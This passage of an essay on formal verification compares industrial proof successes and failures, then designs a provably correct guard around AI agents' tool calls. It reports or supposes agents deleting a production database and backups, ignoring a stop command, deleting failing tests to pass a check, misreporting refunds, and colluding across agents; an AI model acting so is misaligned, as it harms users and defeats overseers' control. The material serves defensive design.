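The objection is strong against replacing neural networks altogether but weaker against checking what they do, because a check on every action works just as well when the actions come from a loop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not specify how a car plans its driving, so a neural network could choose each manoeuvre while a small program enforced the limits on acceleration and braking.

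Such a check needs a rule that a program can evaluate before the system acts. The rule for following distance is one line of algebra. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust rule to stop a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens when they do.

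## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

A rule that a program can evaluate before a system acts is one of several conditions that may explain why some proofs held up in service and others did not. The cases suggest seven:

- Property: people can state precisely what the system must do, and they agree on it.
- Environment: engineering or a narrow interface limits what the outside world can do to the system.
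- Structure: the states are few, or regular enough for a manageable set of rules to cover them all.
- Re-proof: the system changes slowly, or engineers can renew the proof cheaply.
- Trusted base: every action passes through a small part of the system, and little else has to be right.
- Safe state: the system can always fall back to a harmless condition.
- Reward: a buyer or regulator makes the proof worth its cost.

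The table rates nine cases, and some of the ratings are debatable. It omits RSS and the AI-written proofs of 2026 because nobody knows yet how they will hold up in service.

| Case | Property | Environment | Structure | Re-proof | Trusted base | Safe state | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | success |
| seL4 | yes | yes, except timing | yes | partly | yes | varies | partly | success |
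| Airbus flight control | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | yes | success |
| Cloud access policies | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | success |
| VIPER | partly | partly | yes | no | no | yes | yes | proof unfinished |
| VAX kernel | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | too little | cancelled |
| WPA2 handshake | partly | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | attack |
| Three distributed systems | partly | no | yes | untested | no | partly | no | 16 bugs |
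| ACAS X prototypes | yes | partly | no | yes | no | no | partly | property false |

A condition is not necessary if a success lacked it, and not sufficient if a failure had it. All four successes had an agreed property, a bounded environment and a regular structure. The VAX kernel had these too, but it took too long and too few customers wanted it.

### A property that users can rely on

Nobody disputed the properties in the WPA2 proof, but they did not imply that users' traffic would stay secret, which is what users wanted. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. So besides being agreed on, a property must cover what people rely on the proof for. Airbus met this condition by limiting what it claimed to prove. It proved that its programs were free of run-time errors and tested the control laws separately.

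Such a property can be hard to write even when everyone knows what they want. *Formal Methods*, a 2009 survey of 62 industrial projects by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, describes Mondex, an electronic cash card from the 1990s. The team had little trouble formalising the card's design, but found it much harder to express the security properties, such as "no value is created", in a form that the design provably satisfied. A very small change to the design would have helped, but the programmers were too far along to make it easily. The 200-page proof, done by hand, exposed a security flaw in a minor protocol, which the developers corrected. In 1999 Mondex became the first product to earn the security rating ITSEC E6, which requires such a proof.

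The formal specification can also come after the program. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, describe such a case at the Sizewell-B nuclear power station. The American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code for the reactor's protection system without a formal specification. The British regulator decided that the software needed formal verification, so engineers translated the design documents into mathematics by hand. The work lasted from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and occupied more than 80 people at its peak. A review attributed the high cost largely to the manual translation.

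### Environments that engineers closed

In each of the four successes, somebody built the closed world the proof needed. Metro operators put doors on their platforms. seL4 uses the processor's memory protection to confine programs, and Amazon sends an agent's tool calls through a gateway. Airbus engineers wrote programs that receive a fixed set of inputs with known ranges.

A narrow interface can serve the same purpose in a setting that nobody controls. The Maeslant barrier protects the port of Rotterdam from storm surges. Its software uses a limited set of weather data to decide when to close the barrier, although it cannot predict everything the sea will do. According to Woodcock and colleagues, the developers modelled the decision-making part of the software and its interfaces, and checked the design with the model checker SPIN, but did not verify the code. The finished system has had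 no major reported defects.

In several failures, the proof assumed a limit that nothing enforced. WPA2 devices could reuse counter values before the patch, and the network could deliver the same message twice to one of the distributed systems. The Danish railway proofs also assume a limit, that trains stop at closed signals, but onboard computers enforce it.

An environment can also be closed for one property and open for another. Spectre left seL4's integrity theorem intact but exposed leaks that its confidentiality theorem did not cover.

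### Regular structure instead of few states

Formal assurance can work without a finite state space. Theorem proving covers infinitely many states, and Zelkova reasons about wildcards that match text of any length. In *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman et al.), Rod Chapman of Amazon explains that the company's proofs hold for all users, networks and configurations, so customers don't have to test "a nearly infinite state space".

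A finite state space is not enough either. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes two projects at the avionics company Rockwell Collins. One concerned a program that routes flight information to cockpit screens. Its design had 16,117 basic blocks in five components, the largest of which could reach 1.5 × 10³⁷ states. But it used only true-or-false values and values chosen from short lists, so a model checker could handle it. The developers checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions.

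The other program computed commands for the six control surfaces of an unmanned aircraft. It had just over 2,000 blocks, about an eighth as many as the first program, but it repeatedly manipulated tables of floating-point numbers, which store fractions approximately. It also had a finite number of states, because a computer stores each floating-point number in a fixed number of bits. To analyse it, the team had to convert these numbers to whole numbers, which lost precision. The analysis found five errors but could not prove that no others remained.

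In the successes, a few rules apply again and again. An interlocking has far fewer possible updates than states, and Airbus's generated code repeats a small set of patterns. A trained network has no such repetition. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 units, but every unit has different weights, so a solver must work through each network's particular numbers.

### Proofs that keep up with change

Access policies change all the time, but proofs about them still work because a solver repeats the check automatically. Automation also helped in conventional engineering. In Miller's cockpit-screen program, developers sometimes changed the design daily. At first, someone had to help translate each new version for the model checker. Once the translation was automatic and took only minutes, the developers wrote their own properties and checked them after every design change.

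seL4 shows that expensive re-proof can also be acceptable. When a change breaks a proof, the team assigns people to repair it, as Andronick (2019), in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, explains, and the change has to wait. Some repairs have taken more than a year, but the kernel is small and its users can wait for a new feature.

Both cases fit a more general condition. Let R be the time it takes to renew the proof, and T the time for which users will accept the old version. The proof keeps up if

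R < T

Both are very short for an access policy but can be long for a new seL4 feature. The VAX kernel failed this test because its computers became outdated before the team had even finished the specification.

R also falls with practice. Rockwell Collins spent 3,390 hours specifying a processor called the AAMP5 and proving 11 of its instructions, or 308 hours per instruction. Its next processor, the AAMP-FV, took about 38 hours per instruction, partly because it had a simpler design made for verification. The team also reused earlier proofs, and the processor's designers had learned to write the formal specifications themselves.

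AI may lower the cost much further. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that translates working cryptographic code into Lean and has AI provers complete the proofs. The code is checked against mathematical specifications from separate libraries.

If proofs took no effort, the condition on effort would disappear, but the conditions on the property and the environment would remain. In the earlier failures, such proofs could have filled some of the gaps between VIPER's levels. They would have saved the VAX team time, but the product would still have lacked Ethernet and enough buyers. They would not have prevented the attack on WPA2 or most of the bugs in the distributed systems, which lay outside what the proofs covered. No prover could have proved the early ACAS X table safe, because some of its advice was unsafe.

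### Substitutes for a guard and a safe state

Airbus's engineers analysed their whole flight-control program instead of passing every action through a small guard. They could do this because they had written the program to be easy to analyse. A guard is more important when a system contains parts that nobody can verify, such as the camera software on the helicopter or a language model. So engineers need either a program they can analyse completely or a guard that the unverified parts cannot bypass.

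A trusted base must be correct as well as small. Woodcock and colleagues report that the floating-point unit of the T800, a microprocessor from the British company Inmos, had two known bugs in its microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip. A translation program introduced one after the proved stage, and an engineer introduced the other while optimising its output by hand. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that random testing of a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software the program relies on when it runs.

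Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Using several checkers reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Anthropic had two independent external checkers examine its own proof of the theorem.

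A safe state is not necessary either, since an aircraft in flight has none. Without one, engineers have to prove more. Airbus had to show that its programs would not crash and that each task would finish in time, whereas a railway can respond to many faults by stopping trains. VIPER had a safe state, because it halted on certain errors, but its proof was still incomplete. A safe state makes proofs easier and, if the fault triggers the fallback, limits the damage when an assumption turns out to be false.

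### Who gains from the proof

The reward that the VAX kernel lacked doesn't have to come from a regulator. Certification standards applied to only 30% of the projects in the survey by Woodcock and colleagues. Inmos gained time, because the formal development of the T800's floating-point unit finished at least three months before a conventional one that ran in parallel. Delay cost Inmos an estimated $1 million a month.

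Tony Hoare, a founder of program proof, expected companies to adopt verification for fear of lawsuits. Andronick recounts that they didn't because a company could always defend itself by showing that it had followed the usual practice, which did not include proofs. Railway and aviation standards changed that in their industries by naming formal methods as an accepted or recommended technique.

The B method allows a rough comparison between railways and other industries. ter Beek and colleagues report that the original version, used to develop software, has recently declined outside railways, partly because it takes expertise and exhaustive proofs are expensive. The mathematics is the same in every industry, so something else must explain the difference. Railways have standards that favour proof, but they also have stable rules and technology, so we can't tell how much the standards contribute.

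Rewards can also encourage premature claims. VIPER's sellers benefited from advertising a proof before anyone had finished it. A reward helps only if someone independent confirms what the proof covers before anyone pays the reward.

### Whether the team is an eighth condition

Andronick attributes much of seL4's success to the way people worked together. Kernel developers and proof experts worked as a single team, preferably on the same floor. A proof engineer could walk over and ask whether a change that simplified the proof would slow the kernel. The team gave speed the same priority as correctness, which later helped attract users.

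Other cases support this view. Jones and Thomas describe a long collaboration between IBM and the University of Oxford on CICS, software that banks and shops used to process transactions. The team specified parts of it in Z, a mathematical notation, and the work won a Queen's Award in 1992. When some of the participants met in 2011, they found little trace of Z at IBM's laboratory. Two of them blamed less sympathetic managers and a shortage of supporters inside the company, since some supporters had moved to other jobs. VIPER had a similar weakness, because Cohn had to verify a design other people had made.

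Yet a single team isn't necessary. Astrée succeeded even though certification rules required the people verifying Airbus's software to work separately from its designers. The Astrée developers and the Airbus engineers cooperated closely on the tool, however, so success may depend on some kind of communication. Andronick's account also comes from inside a successful group and does not compare it with similar groups that failed.

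### What the surveys found

The survey by Woodcock and colleagues is the broadest attempt to compare such projects. It covers 62 projects. People who had worked on 56 of them answered a questionnaire, and the team took information about the other six from published reports. The table shows how formal methods affected the projects.

| | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
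| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

The survey answers suggest that a project's size alone does not prevent formal methods from succeeding. Of the projects that reported their size, about a third had 1,000–10,000 lines of code, a third had 10,000–100,000, and a third had 100,000–1,000,000. But the survey cannot show what separates success from failure, because it includes almost no failures. Of the respondents, 95% agreed that the use of formal methods had been successful, 5% had mixed opinions, and nobody disagreed.

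An earlier study by Dan Craigen and colleagues (1993) examined 12 industrial cases in more depth. It found that regulators' support gave companies an important motive, and that software tools were neither necessary nor sufficient. Woodcock and colleagues thought the point about tools was out of date by 2009, when hardly anyone would have attempted an industrial project without them. Zelkova and AI-written proofs confirm this, since the first could not exist without solvers, nor the second without proof checkers.

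*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 specialists what keeps companies from using these methods more widely. The most common answer, chosen by 71.5%, was that engineers lack training. Only 26.9% chose high cost without immediate benefit. The survey asked why companies don't start, whereas WPA2 and IronFleet show what can go wrong after somebody has finished a proof. Its list of answers did not include wrong assumptions about the environment. The results therefore don't contradict the cases, in which the environment and the specification caused most of the trouble.

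### Few cases and missing failures

Seven conditions, each present or absent, give 128 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. An industry's wealth and caution, for example, may explain why it has written rules, controlled surroundings and money for proofs. Railways had all seven conditions, so we cannot tell from their success which ones mattered.

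Published reports probably overstate how often formal methods succeed, because failures are less likely to be published. Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts succeed, and that people publish every success but only a tenth of the failures. Readers would see 30 successes and 7 failures, an apparent success rate of 81%. In *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a shorter report on the same 62 projects, Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from their review. They also note that very few published reports describe a second use of the methods, although 75% of respondents intended to use them again. In *Formal Methods*, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) saw many individual successes but no real change in how the industry develops software.

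Some successes are missing as well. One expert surveyed by Garavel and colleagues said that secretive companies do not publish theirs. These unpublished successes may include cases that met fewer of the conditions.

The missing cases weaken some conclusions more than others. Airbus's success without a safe state shows that a safe state isn't necessary, however many other cases are missing. The claim that a bounded environment is necessary is less secure, because a single unpublished success without one would refute it. But the claim also has logical support, because a proof of E, M ⊨ P gives no guarantee when E is false. If nothing keeps E true, the system's users are relying on luck.

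## Which conditions AI agents can be engineered to meet

An AI agent by itself meets few of the seven conditions. Nobody can write down everything it should do, its language model is too large to verify, and it may read text from strangers. Engineers can still meet several conditions by building a guard around the model and proving a property of the guard.

### A guard for refunds

The agent has three tools, which look up orders, refund money on orders and send emails. The shop requires that total refunds on an order never exceed the order's price. To enforce this, the guard has to keep a record of earlier refunds. If it only compared each refund with the price, it would allow refunds of $50 and then $40 on an $80 order, a total of $90.

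Let p(o) be the price of order o, and R(o) the total of all refunds the guard has allowed on it. The rule is the invariant

R(o) ≤ p(o) for every order o

When the model requests a refund of a dollars on order o, the guard takes these steps:

1. If the order does not exist or a is not greater than zero, it refuses.
2. If R(o) + a > p(o), it refuses.
3. Otherwise, it adds a to R(o) and then instructs the payment service to pay a dollars.

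It lets every lookup and every email through.

The proof is by induction over calls. Before the first call, R(o) is 0 for every order and no price is negative, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds after n calls. If the next call is a lookup, an email or a refund that the guard refuses, no total changes. If the guard allows a refund of a for order o, the new total R(o) + a is at most p(o), because the guard checked this in step 2, and no other total changes. The invariant therefore holds after n + 1 calls, and so after any number of calls. The table shows three requests for an $80 order.

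| Request | Total before | Test | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $50 | $0 | 0 + 50 ≤ 80 | allow | $50 |
| Refund $40 | $50 | 50 + 40 > 80 | refuse | $50 |
| Refund $30 | $50 | 50 + 30 ≤ 80 | allow | $80 |

This proof covers only the guard's record. To extend it to the money actually refunded, the shop has to assume that the payment service pays exactly the amount requested, that an order's recorded price never changes, and that the agent cannot pay refunds by another route. The guard must also handle one request at a time. If two copies read a total of $0 at the same moment, one could allow $50 and the other $40, just as two railway controllers could both read red and turn both signals green.

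*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a more general guard of this kind, with a core verified in Lean. The guard can, for example, let an agent send a report once to one particular address. Here too, the proofs assume one call at a time, and the guard updates its record before the tool runs, so a failed call still uses up the agent's permission. In the shop, a failed $50 payment would leave only $30 available until an employee corrected the record. Updating the record after the payment would be worse, because a guard that crashed between the two steps could pay twice.

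### Any model behind the guard

The induction covers every call the language model could make, whatever the reason for it. In the claim E, M ⊨ P, the guard is the system M, and the language model is part of the environment E, which may request anything in any order. The proof therefore still holds if the shop switches to a newer model or an attacker misleads the current one with planted instructions. seL4's isolation theorems cover arbitrary programs for the same reason. The guard also easily meets the condition on structure, because it keeps only one total per order and a few kinds of step cover all cases.

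Several designs from 2026 rely on this idea. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an attacker that knows all the rules and may split a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps. No attack got past the guard in their two test scenarios, a series of money transfers and an attempt to smuggle out data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves results "for every oracle", where the oracle stands for the model. *ToolFence* (2026) assumes that a trusted controller stands between the model and its tools, but not that the model can resist planted instructions. When He and colleagues tested Soteria, the choice of model affected how many tasks the agent completed, but not whether it kept to the formal rules.

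An invariant also holds over long tasks. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, who calculated that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success after 1,000 steps. The refund limit is as certain after 1,000 calls as after one, although the agent may still fail at its task.

However, a more capable model may be better at finding places where the assumptions are false, such as a bug in the guard or another way to reach the payment service. Wu and colleagues assume that the model can neither bypass nor alter the guard. Engineers can help make this true by keeping passwords away from the agent. In Strands Box, an AWS sandbox for agents, the agent holds only placeholders for configured passwords to outside services, and a gateway outside its control inserts the real ones (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). NVIDIA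 describes a similar arrangement for OpenShell. An agent that never has the payment service's password can't use it to pay a refund directly.

### What the refund proof leaves open

The proof does not show that the customer deserved the refund. The shop could add a rule, enforced by the guard, that the warehouse must first scan the returned goods. But the warehouse might scan a box of stones, and the rule would refuse a refund to a customer whose parcel never arrived. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports a similar point from the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda, that a finance department can set a refund limit, but somebody has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. An agent can therefore meet the condition on the property only for the parts of the job that people can reduce to precise rules.

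The proof also assumes that the order data are correct. If the database lists the price as $800 instead of $80, the guard will allow refunds of up to $800. A guard can check whether data are plausible. For example, *ConfGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that plan machine maintenance, compares values with a calibrated physical model of the machine. A check like this can reject a physically impossible reading but would still accept a false one that is physically possible.

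Finally, the email may be dishonest. The model could write that the shop refunded $80 when it refunded only $50. The shop could prevent this by using fixed texts in which the guard fills in the amount from its own record, but the agent could then no longer answer questions that those texts don't cover.

### Harm through permitted actions

The guard limits the refunds on each order, but not how many orders the agent can refund. If the shop has 10,000 orders at $80 each, the agent could refund all of them, paying out $800,000 without breaking the rule. The shop can add a limit on the daily total. Strands Box supports such rules because its checkpoints share a history of what the agent has done. One of AWS's examples caps payments at $100 a day, and another blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data. A cap of $2,000 a day would limit how much the shop can lose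 daily through refunds, but it would also delay legitimate refunds after a product recall.

Free text is harder to limit. An email could ask a customer for a card number, or reveal another customer's address in words that no filter recognises. The guard can at least restrict each email to the email address on the order, so fewer people could receive a leak.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a stricter guard that removes certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content and restores them only when a trusted input grants them again. This works well for an agent that rarely reads untrusted content. But a customer-service agent reads it in every message, so it would lose the refund tool just when it needed it, and an employee would have to restore it each time.

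Several agents together can also do what none of them may do alone. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot contact outsiders, while a second can email outsiders but cannot read the records. If the first agent sends the second a record, the second can email it to anyone without either agent breaking its own rules. The refund limit fails in a similar way if two agents have separate guards with separate records, because each agent could refund $80 on the same order. One solution is to give all agents a single guard that keeps one shared record and tracks where data came from. Agents may then have to wait for each other, since the guard handles one request at a time.

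Commercial tools cover only part of this problem. In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which blocks an agent's tool calls unless a rule permits them. It also checks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that support for multi-agent systems is still only planned. CBINEWS adds that the analysis covers the gateway the customer specifies and does not rule out the agent reaching another one.

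### Changing the tools and the rules

Replacing the model requires no new proof, but adding a tool does, because the induction has to cover the new tool. Suppose the shop gives the agent a tool for changing orders. After a $50 refund on an $80 order, the agent could remove an item and lower the price to $40, which breaks the invariant. The guard would have to refuse any change that would lower the price below the amount already refunded. The extra proof is short, but someone has to notice that it is needed.

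When a permission can be used only once, widening it can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The first permission on its list covers B, the second covers A, and the guard always uses the first available permission that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, because the second permission covers only A. It can now delete A a second time, which the original rules did not allow.

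Their method checks whether every sequence of calls that worked under the old rules still works under the new ones. They tested it on 51 rule changes they wrote themselves. It approved all 21 changes that preserved the agent's tasks and none of the 30 that did not. Safety needs a separate check. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves every task but also lets the agent send a second email.

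The trusted base grows with the agent's freedom. For the refund guard, it might consist of a page of code, the order database and the payment service. A coding agent runs its own commands and programs, so Strands Box has to interpret shell commands and Python code as well as check tool calls and network traffic. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that this is more code to trust and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the rules. AWS has tested this code extensively. Customers can also give an agent direct access to some files, and the rules don't apply to what it does with those files.

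### Refusing, pausing and undoing

For the refund guard, refusing is close to a safe state, because the shop keeps its money and the customer waits until an employee can decide. In other jobs, refusing or pausing can do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. If a hospital's agent refuses to order a drug because a form is incomplete, the patient may go without it. So engineers have to choose a fallback for each task, and sometimes the only safe one is a person who can take over in time.

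Engineers can also make actions reversible. The shop could hold each email for ten minutes and each refund until the next day, so that employees can cancel them. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files, which its owner can discard. *Tether* (2026) combines a verified policy engine with a sandbox that runs the agent's actions as transactions, a database technique in which a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all. These measures take time, and they don't work for every action, such as revealing a password to a stranger.

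Reversibility also fails if the agent can destroy the means of undoing its actions. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) recounts a founder's report that a coding agent deleted his company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. A guard could have enforced a rule that the agent may never delete a backup, and a solver could check that the agent's permissions allow no exceptions. In another case, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, even though she had told it to stop. A stop command should go to the guard, which can refuse all further calls whatever the model does.

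### Who writes and maintains the rules

Many companies have nothing comparable to the written signalling rules that railway engineers could start from. The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that most company policies are in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody recorded. Where written rules exist, there may be too many of them. LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company that plans to use Greenlight, has to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks.

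Greenlight has a language model draft the rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. A solver then looks for contradictions, though Dickson points out that mathematics can prove that a rule book is consistent but not that it is right. Before employees approve a proposed rule, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. AWS also expects outside firms to help. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told an audience of these firms that customers "need your help".

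Once a company's agents are at work, Greenlight can propose new rules based on their recent actions. If employees approve these proposals without much thought, the rules may gradually expand to permit whatever the agents already do. The rules can also be hard to review. Brooker concedes that the policy language of Strands Box can look hard to read and write, and recommends coding agents for the job. A shop manager who can't read a formula can still check its consequences, for example by asking whether the guard would allow $90 in refunds on an $80 order.

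Companies have a reason to pay for this work. Garman says that a lack of trust keeps customers from deploying agents, so a credible guarantee has commercial value. A narrow job may also require little work, as Soteria's benchmarks did.

### Four kinds of agent

The table grades four kinds of agent by how much a proof about a guard could guarantee. The grades are judgements and assume that the guard is well built.

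| Kind of agent | What a guard can guarantee | Environment | Fallback | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business agent with fixed tools | limits on amounts, recipients and the order of steps | closed, if every call passes the guard | refuse and ask a person | good |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | what it can read, change and send | closed until the code leaves the sandbox | discard the copy | good for containment, fair for the code |
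| Agent on the open web | spending limits and a list of permitted sites | open | stop, though often too late | poor |
| Robot among people | limits on speed, force and distance | open | stop, which is not always safe | poor |

Business agents best meet the conditions for formal assurance because their tools have names and numbers that a rule can refer to, and because the companies that use these agents control the databases and payment systems behind the tools. The drawback is that the agents can do only what their designers foresaw.

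A sandbox can contain a coding agent well, but its rules no longer apply once somebody runs the agent's code elsewhere, so the code needs its own proof or review. A rule in Strands Box can allow an agent to upload code only after all tests pass, but the agent could satisfy that rule by deleting the failing tests, unless another rule protects them.

On the open web, a guard often can't determine what an action will do. The same click on "Continue" may open the next page or place an order, depending on a website that somebody else controls and can change at any time. Restricting the agent to reading pages would prevent most purchases, but it also couldn't book a flight. Even reading can leak information, because the agent may put private data into the address of the page it requests. A bank card with a low limit guarantees a cap on the agent's spending but doesn't restrict anything else it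 does.

Robots, like self-driving cars, have to detect people correctly and predict how they might move. Stopping is often safe, but not for a robot that is lifting a patient out of bed. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, but they add that the guarantees from such monitoring cover only single steps or short periods. A robot behind a factory fence would earn a better grade, because the fence keeps people out of its way and it can usually stop without hurting anyone.
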